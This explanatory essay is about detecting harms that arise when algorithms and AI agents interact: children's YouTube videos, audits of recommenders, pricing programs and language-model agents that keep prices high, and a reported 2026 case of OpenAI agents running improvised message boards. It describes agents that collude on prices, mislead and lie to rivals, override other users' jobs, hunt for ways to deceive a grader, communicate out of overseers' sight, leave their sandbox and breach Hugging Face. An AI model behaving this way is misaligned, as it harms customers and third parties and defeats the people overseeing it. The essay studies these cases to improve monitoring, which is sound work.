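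The business of making children's videos for YouTube depended on volume. In the talk *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube*, Bridle (2018) described violent scenes that algorithms had assembled from cartoon characters, and unknown makers who produced them for advertising revenue. Bridle noted that one harmless video, of a man opening chocolate eggs with toys inside, had 30 million views, that its channel had 8 billion, and that YouTube reported 10 million videos of "surprise eggs".

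Suppose a video made from a template costs $20 and earns $1 per thousand views. It breaks even at 20,000 views, but one that reaches 30 million earns $30,000, enough to pay for 1,500 more. A producer can therefore upload hundreds of combinations of characters, songs and toys without knowing which will succeed. The recommender shows the videos to children and promotes the ones that keep them watching, and producers then copy those. If a frightening scene holds a toddler's attention, it will spread whether or not the producers or YouTube want frightening videos.

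The recommender would have had little to spread if it could choose only from professionally made cartoons, and the makers of cheap variants would have had few viewers without the recommender. How far this loop counts as an interaction harm depends on how many of the producers were programs. Bridle could not always tell whether a person or a script had made a video, but people certainly made many of them. Part of the response to the recommender was therefore human, as it was when political parties adapted to Facebook's ranking.

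Parents noticed the videos before Bridle did. In March 2017 the BBC reported complaints about counterfeit cartoons, including one in which Peppa Pig has a terrifying visit to the dentist. YouTube evidently knew something about the problem by June, when it barred adverts from videos that showed family characters behaving violently or offensively. The New York Times reported on disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app two days before Bridle's essay first appeared. The loop's start date is unknown, so we can't reliably say how long it went undetected, but at least eight months passed between the first press reports and a strong response.

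On 22 November 2017 YouTube said it had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed adverts from 3 million videos since June, and from another 500,000 under a stricter reading of the rule. It also promised to restrict more videos by age and block inappropriate comments. Removing the adverts was probably the most useful step, because it cut the income that paid for more such videos. YouTube cut that income further in January 2020, when it stopped personalised adverts on children's videos after a $170 million settlement of a separate complaint about children's privacy.

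A recommender's owner usually learns of bad content from complaints, dislikes and people who stop watching. Those signals would have worked badly here, because a two-year-old does not complain to the platform and may watch an upsetting video to the end. A better alarm would have flagged new channels that used the names of several companies' characters and got most of their views from recommendations. It would also have constantly flagged toy reviewers, so someone would have had to watch a sample. At a few minutes a video, a small team could have checked the hundred most-viewed channels in a week.

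### Audits with artificial accounts

Researchers use algorithm audits to measure how often YouTube recommends bad videos, which casual viewing can't show. In an audit, they feed a system chosen inputs and record what comes out. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes audits that use "sock puppets", artificial users run by a script that watches videos as a person might. Researchers then compare what the site recommends to each account.

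The results conflict, partly because the designs differ. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) divides earlier work into three types. Some audits used accounts with no history. These accounts get generic recommendations, so the audits probably underestimate any drift towards extreme videos. Studies of real users include the effect of their history but cannot separate what YouTube suggested from what the users were looking for anyway. The third type uses trained accounts, which first watch a set of videos on one theme so that they have a history whose contents the researchers know exactly.

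*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* used 100,000 trained accounts and found that recommendations led users, especially right-leaning ones, towards more biased and increasingly radical videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. Their accounts first copied the viewing histories of real people, then either continued to watch what the person had watched or followed only the recommendations. The accounts that followed only the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos on average. Audits of misinformation have found accounts moving both towards and away from it. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) cites one in which accounts that had been watching false claims were shown fewer of them after watching debunking videos.

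These findings are compatible. A recommender can offer more partisan videos to a partisan account than to a blank one, and still offer fewer than a committed partisan would choose unaided. The first comparison shows that the recommender responds to a person's history, and the second shows that it is not the main cause of what that person watches. The second is more useful for judging a claim of harm because it compares the recommendations with what the person would have chosen without them.

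A test's result also depends on how the script browses. Suppose 3% of recommendations lead to an extreme video. An account that follows 20 in a row has a 46% chance of reaching at least one, while a more typical user, who follows three and then searches for something else, has a 9% chance.

Artificial accounts also have no social connections. *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations* (2024) objects that audits of YouTube leave out social signals, which matter because people may welcome a post that a friend liked but reject the same post from a stranger. This omission makes audits with artificial accounts a poor fit for Facebook or X.

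Audits are even more limited at detecting interaction harms. A few thousand accounts are too few to change what producers make, so an audit measures only how the recommender treats the videos that exist that week. It would not have revealed that Polish parties were writing angrier posts because of Facebook's ranking, or that toy channels were multiplying because of YouTube's. Repeating the same audit every month would help, because a change in the supply of videos would change the results for identical accounts. Researchers would then have to find out whether the producers or the recommender had changed first.

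### Access to platform data under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must let qualified researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, use data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Academics vetted by a national regulator can also obtain internal data, but they must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

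Both kinds are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to minors or to elections. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets. Under the detailed rules, researchers may request, for example, records of what individual users were shown, data behind recommendations and the results of experiments on new features. Comparable records would have settled much of the argument over YouTube and shown outsiders what Facebook's staff learned in 2019.

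The early results were mostly disputes about access. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Vetted researchers could apply for internal data only from 29 October 2025, and a regulator can take months to decide on an application, so they had little chance to work with internal data before 2026.

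The procedure suits slow harms better than fast ones. Researchers have to name a risk and specify the data before seeing any of it, so they need a suspicion to start from. Parents' complaints in March 2017 could have given them one about children's videos. Vickers needed only a browser in the Gannett case, where the relevant records belonged to a newspaper publisher, advertising exchanges and verification companies, most of which are not large platforms under the Act.

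## Simulations and laboratory experiments

In a simulation, researchers control every participant, whereas those who audit YouTube with artificial accounts control the viewer but not the people who make the videos. They can also stop a run, change one thing and restart from the same point. This lets them test directly whether programs keep prices high by responding to each other, which economists could only infer for German petrol stations. The results could have served as a warning only if they appeared early enough and the simulated markets were similar enough to real ones.

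### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market without instructing either to cooperate. Each product cost $1 to make (the currency is arbitrary). Two competing sellers who considered only their current profit would both charge about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge about $1.92. The programs could choose from 15 prices, from slightly below $1.47 to slightly above $1.92. They could not communicate, had no information about demand, and stored only the two prices from the previous period.

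Both used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices the two sellers could have charged last time, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge now. The cell *Q*(*s*, *a*) holds its current estimate of all future profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

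new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (π + δ × highest *Q* in the next row)

Here π is the profit it has just earned, δ is the weight it gives to the future, and α sets how fast new experience replaces old. It usually charges the price with the highest value in the row, but sometimes picks one at random, and does so less often over time.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues calculated the profit gain

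Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is now the average profit per firm once the programs have settled, πᴺ is the profit under competition and πᴹ the profit under monopoly. Δ is 0 for competition and 1 for monopoly. For every 100 potential customers, each firm earns $22.29 under competition and $33.75 under monopoly, so a firm that earns $32 has a Δ of about 0.85.

They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout. In the version they studied most closely, it averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

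### Forcing one program to cut its price

Prices can also be high because both programs have learned badly. In a 2008 experiment, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output, which raised prices, and they called this collusion. But Calvano and colleagues point out that the effect was even larger when the programs had no memory. A program without memory cannot retaliate against a rival's earlier price cut, so something other than the threat of retaliation must have raised those prices.

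Most of the extra profit disappeared when Calvano and colleagues removed their pricing programs' memory, and also when the programs gave little weight to future profits. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.35, the profit gain (Δ) was only 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the programs having just 15 prices to choose from.

Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow the strategies they had learned. The rival cut its price in the next period. The first program also kept its price low, and in most cases both had returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

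At one common starting point, both programs charged $1.78, and the rival responded by charging about $1.54. The profits below follow from the model's demand formula.

| Period | Price after forced cut or response | Rival's price | Profit of the program that cut, per 100 potential customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $1.78 | $1.78 | $32.30 |
| Forced cut | $1.60 | $1.78 | $35.50 |
| Next period | about $1.54 | about $1.54 | $25.00 |

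The cut gains $3.20 but loses $7.30 in the next period alone. But any competitor might respond to a price cut with one of its own. By the same formula, a seller who thought only about today's profit would answer $1.60 with about $1.53, so a response of $1.54 is no harsher than ordinary competition. The programs' behavior before and after the price war is better evidence. At $1.78, each was passing up a 10% increase in profit, and both later returned to a position where they passed it up again. After small forced cuts, both programs also lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point.

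Researchers still disagree about whether punishment keeps prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites a rival explanation by Banchio and Mantegazza, in which programs that learn at the same time make correlated errors in their estimates, and these errors keep prices high without punishment. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, raises a similar doubt about an experiment in which programs took turns setting prices. Their undercutting seemed to serve immediate profit more than the protection of a cartel. The forced price cut is much stronger evidence than a high price, but it shows only that a cut would be unprofitable, not that the programs learned to avoid cuts for that reason. Under both explanations, customers pay too much because of how two programs learn together.

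### Learning time and realism

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That would be eight years if each period lasted five minutes. German stations that adopted pricing software changed their prices an average of nine times a day, and at that rate the programs would take more than 250 years to settle.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a company could train its program in a simulation before using it. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. Training in advance therefore helps, but most of what a program learns applies only to the partner it trained with.

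That complicates one of their proposals, that authorities should demand suspected pricing programs and test them in a copy of the market, because a program tested against an unfamiliar opponent could look harmless. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites an experiment in which trained programs met new partners with learning switched off and, on average, went back to competitive prices. An authority would need to obtain both companies' programs in their trained state and run them against each other.

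Newer learning methods may learn to collude faster. The 2021 review describes one that did so faster than Q-learning but earned lower profits in the end. Against ordinary Q-learning, it exploited the slower program instead of colluding with it. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern method that can set any price instead of choosing from a list, and found the same pattern of reward and punishment in the simulations that succeeded.

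The objection that real companies may not use such programs is harder to answer. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in pricing, and cites work in which collusion vanished when the programs experimented enough. Calvano and colleagues did test more realistic markets, but they added one complication at a time, whereas a real market has all of them at once. Δ stayed at 0.7 or above when demand varied at random or one firm had much lower costs, but it fell below 0.6 when a competitor kept entering and leaving.

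### Pricing agents based on language models

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are already trained, so the objection about learning time does not apply to them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same simulated market. In each period, an agent received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with its own earlier notes, and then chose a price. The researchers instructed it to seek long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or retaliation or tell it that the competitor was a program.

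The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. The first told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. The first version brought profits close to the monopoly level, while the second produced an average profit of $28.62, a Δ of 0.55. Most of that difference came from a change in ordinary business advice. At one price a day, each run would take less than ten months.

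The newer GPT-5.2 earned an average of $27.19 across 21 runs in February 2026 with the profitability instructions, a Δ of 0.43. This is well below GPT-4's result with the same instructions but still far from the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also looked for a reason in the agents' plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound runs to an early period, replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Deleting the other notes could itself have affected prices, but sentences about undercutting, inserted the same way, lowered prices by nearly the same amount.

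Their evidence of punishment is weaker than Calvano and colleagues' because they measured how agents responded to each other's prices during ordinary runs, without forcing an agent to cut its price. When the rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the profitability instructions charged about 1 cent less in the next period. Even after these responses built up, a seller who permanently cut its price from $1.78 to $1.60 would bring the rival's price down only to about $1.74, and would earn 5% more than before. A large, deliberate cut might provoke a stronger response than these small movements suggest. If not, the agents were avoiding price wars even though their rivals would barely have retaliated.

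The high prices also look fragile. When agents with the two versions of the instructions competed, the one told about undercutting earned more, so a seller who compared results would have a reason to switch to that version.

The most practical finding for a monitor may be that asking a program whether it will collude is useless. When asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion, ChatGPT answered that it would not. A merchant who accepted this answer in good faith could still end up with the prices GPT-4 set in the experiment.

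### Agents that can write to each other

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 kinds of group failure, some with messages between agents and some without. Sellers drifted into keeping prices high, and in another scenario a few agents repeatedly captured the cheap computing time that all of them needed. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed to stop this. The researchers kept the agents' roles and goals fixed and changed only how they interacted, such as who could write to whom, which is a good way to distinguish harm caused by interaction from a fault in one agent. They describe the failures as frequent, but they built the scenarios to look for such failures.

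Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, reported an open price agreement in February 2026. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each model runs a vending machine at the same location as its competitors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals, and Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3. "My pricing coordination worked!" the model wrote. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. The models' instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, so a model might behave differently for a shopkeeper who asked for sensible prices.

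Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less than earlier models, and that the company found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that in other business simulations the newer Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That gap is uncertain because, with so few runs, two models with the same tendency to collude would differ by at least as much about one time in ten.

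An agreement does not always keep prices up. In a July 2026 contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quoted. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to the trade magazine article *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026).

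Such agreements are much easier to detect than matched prices, as long as somebody keeps the messages. A search for messages that propose a price to a competitor would have found both the water cartel and the $2.15 floor immediately. It would also have flagged agreements that collapsed within days, so an investigator would need the prices as well to know whether customers had lost anything.

### Separate agents for separate users

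Agents can also harm their users without planning to. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each one 20 times per arrangement.

In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator completed 64% of the most valuable work possible, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could exchange messages and 7% for a team whose agents could not. Many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a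 run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so a monitor that measured only total output would have rated them as improvements.

Part of the gap exists because the coordinator could see every request. The gap therefore measures the total loss from dividing the work, which includes more than harm from interactions. A comparison in the clinic setting better isolates the effect of messages. Agents there had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 69.5% of cases when they could write to each other, and in 81.0% when they shared only the calendar and patient notes. The other models mostly did no better with messages either.

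In the personal-assistant setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user made a specific request, such as wanting only a side dish. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that completed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent had not yet read it. This suggests that a simple monitor could raise an alarm whenever an agent completes an order with the request unread. Based on the midpoints of the ranges that Paliskara and colleagues report, the alarm would have gone off in about 43% of orders, nearly three quarters of which failed, and would have caught about 60% of all failures.

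Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages also helped. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with the block, the agent honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. The alarm needs only a log of when each message was read, and the agent about to commit can act on it immediately.

Some losses occur without agents reacting to one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents chose between the same options. In all 24 runs where they saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent made the same choice and left capacity unused. A calculation that assumed the agents chose independently accounted for the average loss. This kind of failure is more like the shared advice RealPage gave to landlords than the two booksellers' spiral, and a monitor that looked for agents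 reacting to one another would miss it.

### Whether the warnings came first

*Institutional AI* (2026) traces early descriptions of the danger of pricing programs to Greenwald and Kephart's 1999 work on automated repricing and the feedback loops it creates. Evidence that learning programs could keep prices high by punishing price cuts came in 2018, in the working paper *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. The table compares these dates with the closest cases from real use.

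| Warning | Date | Closest field case | Onset in the field | Warning compared with onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and Kephart | 1999 | Book about flies | February 2011 (estimate) | 12 years before |
| Calvano and colleagues | December 2018 | Amazon's Project Nessie | 2014 or 2015 | about 4 years after |
| Calvano and colleagues | December 2018 | German fuel prices | mid-2017 | about 18 months after |
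| Fish and colleagues | January 2024 | None in the cases covered here | – | – |
| Andon Labs | February 2026 | None in the cases covered here | – | – |
| Paliskara and colleagues | October 2026 | AI agent message boards | earlier in 2026 | months after |

Only the oldest and most general warning clearly preceded its field case, but it was of little practical use because it named no market and nobody was responsible for acting on it. The 2018 paper came after the German software but 19 months before economists published their first estimate of the software's effect. If the experiment had prompted the Bundeskartellamt to buy wholesale price data and examine pairs of stations that matched each other's cuts, it could have gained more than a year.

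The last pair in the table is a loose match, because the agents on the message boards were not serving different users with competing requests. The warning about language models that set prices may have come in time. But Fish and colleagues report that several airlines and a large Chinese second-hand marketplace have started to use generative AI for pricing, so an unidentified field case could already exist.

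### Rates and lags in real use

None of these experiments measures how often harm occurs in real use. Even if all 21 runs of a simulation end in high prices, the result applies only to the market, model and instructions tested. To estimate how often customers overpay, one would need to know how many competing sellers use such agents and what instructions they give them. Suppose 10% of sellers use an agent that keeps prices high only against another like it. If sellers adopt the agent independently, both sellers use one in 1% of two-seller markets. If a supplier sells it to whole neighbourhoods at a time, the figure could be close to 10%, even though the agent behaves the same way.

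A simulation also cannot show how long detection would take in practice, because the researchers choose when the harmful interaction starts and watch from the first period. They can, however, measure how much data a monitor needs. A test that needs 50 periods to recognise high prices would take 50 days if prices change daily and a little over four hours if they change every five minutes. The German case took three years to detect mostly because nobody was running a test.

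## The AI agent message boards of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left messages for one another in two places that nobody had set up for the purpose. One was a server inside OpenAI. Agents that used it went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other was an almost abandoned German wiki. People noticed both early, unlike the rise in German fuel margins. A team at OpenAI saw the internal board after two weeks, and a volunteer was removing the agents' posts from the wiki after nine days. But the breach happened more than six weeks after the team saw the board, and the public didn't hear about the wiki until September.

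Most of the dates for the internal board come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs events on the wiki from its public edit history. The date of the moderator's clean-up comes from *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

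| Date in 2026 | Internal board and Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a first file to the server | |
| 12 May | First message to other agents | |
| 24 May | | First post |
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the board | |
| 2 June | | A volunteer moderator removes posts |
| 16 June | | Activity jumps |
| 21–22 June | | Visits from OpenAI-linked addresses begin, and posts stop a day later |
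| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to an evaluation and let it continue | |
| 4–6 July | The server fails and OpenAI rebuilds it | |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board | |
| 11 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems | |
| 20 July | The two companies make the link | |
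| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role | |
| 4 September | | Outside researchers disclose the posts |

### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in environments that are supposed to keep them apart, but these agents all downloaded software packages from the same internal server. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own.

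The first message appeared on 12 May, which makes that a reasonable onset date, although agents had been writing other files to the server since 20 April. An alarm for any file written there by an agent would have gone off 22 days earlier, but it might also have gone off often for harmless reasons. OpenAI found that agents in training wrote notes to shared systems as a kind of memory, or just to see whether they could. Even these notes mattered, because agents that found them sometimes concluded that other agents were present.

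Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report describes no response by the team. This was probably the best moment to act, because on 11 June OpenAI began training a new model that was designed to be highly persistent and had access to the server and the messages earlier models had left there. The 11 June date comes from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, as summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

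OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply. A monitor that only counted messages would have missed this increase.

On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who had left their warning emails unread, OpenAI's staff read the alert and correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also recognised that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but a test of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking,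 and people who see such alerts regularly may stop worrying about them.

The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Staff found signs that agents had taken control of the server, took it offline and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI, the existence of the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". These leaders still did not know what responders had understood more than a week earlier, on 27 June. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents started a new board the next day.

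Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough to prevent the breach. Taking down the whole server on 5 July, a stronger measure, delayed the agents by only three days. The new model was in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI believes that training reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. To prevent the breach, somebody would have had to realise that the behaviour would come back, and suspend either the model or this kind of test until they had dealt with it. OpenAI suspended both in late July.

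### The new board and the attack

Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), studied the second board in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of nine or ten a minute. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

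Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have solved. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The benchmark's creators say that some tasks may be impossible, so OpenAI could have removed the ones that every model had failed. The drawback is that this would also remove tasks that are merely very hard, which are the most useful for measuring a stronger model.

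Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass. They did not submit these answers, because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, there was no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for the solutions.

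This case fits the definition of an interaction harm less neatly than the two booksellers do. The booksellers' programs did what their owners wanted, whereas these agents did not. A single agent might also have got into Hugging Face by itself, since OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions to one agent. But the scale of the attack, at least, came from interaction. Agents posted stolen credentials on the board for others to use, and Wijk and colleagues found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some agents risked their own task by running experiments to gain information for the group. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

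The board also made a rare behaviour common. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board unprompted, and that a company launches 30,000 agents. (Wijk and colleagues say only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands.) The chance that at least one of them starts a board is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 = 0.95

Once the board exists, other agents only have to find it, which is much easier than thinking of creating one. If the company had first tested 100 agents one at a time, it would have had a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour.

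### Why Hugging Face's early signals did not seem urgent

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on Saturday, 11 July. The security team cut off their access on Monday, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day, about 58 hours after the first intrusion. By then the agents had obtained credentials for several of the company's systems and copied private source code.

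Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credits the discovery to software that uses a language model to sort security signals. The software raised the alarm because several signals fitted together, though none exposed the breach on its own.

A fuller account followed on 27 July, in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a summary by an Italian IT company, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of the company's defences produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them in time and the alerts' priority stayed too low. Kaspersky, a security company, makes a related criticism in *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, which says that Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days without anyone reacting.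 Security systems often record a blocked attempt as information only, because the defence has worked. Kaspersky sells security products and so benefits from such criticism, but its criticism agrees with what Hugging Face has acknowledged.

A simple calculation shows why combining signals is so valuable. Suppose a company has three detectors, and each raises a false alarm on one day in ten. If staff respond whenever any of them goes off, they respond to a false alarm on

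1 − 0.9³ = 27%

of days. If they respond only when all three go off on the same day, false alarms fall to one day in a thousand, or about one every three years. This assumes that the detectors err independently, which is optimistic, because a harmless software update could set off all three. The stricter rule also misses any attack that one detector fails to see. Still, it makes it realistic to wake somebody up for an alarm.

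After the breach, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, even on weekends.

A count of the agents' actions might also have served as an alarm. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including those on other companies' systems. The agents carried out 1,135 of them on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, the day of the first intrusion, so an alarm triggered by the surge would have shortened the breach but given little or no warning of it. Much of the traffic also went through ordinary public services, and investigators had to decode it before they could recognise it. A plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken.

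### How the two companies made the link

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, wanting to know whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity on its internal systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later, and by then the agents had penetrated further into OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation.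 The connection became clear only when the two companies compared their evidence.

The detection lag was 69 days from the first message, and disclosure followed a day later. First notice came after only 14 days. Responders recognised the message board on 27 June, after 46 days. That could be counted as the diagnosis, although they did not see the board as the cause of any serious harm, and the breach was still two weeks away. Measured from the breach, detection took OpenAI nine days.

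This lag was shorter than in most earlier cases, but far more happened during it. During their 58 hours of access to Hugging Face, the agents could pass on each discovery to hundreds of others. A quarterly review of margins, which might have caught the problem in the German fuel market early enough to be useful, would not have helped here.

### What the outside investigators could examine

The investigation by METR and Redwood is the only independent account based on the agents' private reasoning, but it covers a small part of the events. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the material that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their remit excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI is therefore the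 only source for what staff saw on 26 May and decided on 27 June.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

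Critics thought these terms were too narrow. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said they made a truly independent investigation impossible, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups such as METR depend on the companies' goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected how they handled the drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

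Their findings about the agents are detailed and partly unflattering to OpenAI, so there is no good reason to distrust them. The investigation's limits matter more for the question of delay, because finding out why the June alert led to nothing would have required interviews with the people who received it, and these were outside the agreed scope.

Some of the evidence was public anyway. In September another group of researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which reconstructed the hack entirely from traces the agents had left on the open internet.

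### The German wiki

DSEwiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received 20 edits in the ten years before 24 May 2026, when agents began posting lists of links there. The agents were working on timed tasks that required them to look up facts on the web, and OpenAI had meant them to read the internet without writing to it.

From 16 June the agents wrote to one another openly, asking for answers and pooling results. They made about 13,000 edits in a week. Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts in all, and *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 names. An agent can use more than one name, so the number of agents is uncertain. The researchers believe these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI agrees that the two episodes were unrelated.

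The direct harm was slight compared with the breach. Agents filled a volunteer site with clutter and tried to tamper with it. Their task results also became less meaningful, because a copied answer is weak evidence of an agent's own ability. This second harm was an interaction harm, since one agent had to post an answer before another could copy it.

A moderator noticed the posts by 2 June, nine days after the first one appeared, and removed them as spam. On 19 June an agent noticed that pages were disappearing and directed the others to a backup page. About half of the names referred to OpenAI, but anyone can type a company's name into a wiki, so the moderator had no particular reason to suspect a large AI company.

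It would have been easy to set an alarm on this site for more than 20 edits in one day. It would have raised no false alarms in the previous ten years, when there were only 20 edits in total, and it would have gone off by 16 June at the latest. But the moderator already knew that somebody was flooding the site and would have learned nothing more from the alarm. OpenAI could have made better use of one, because it knew where its agents were sending their requests.

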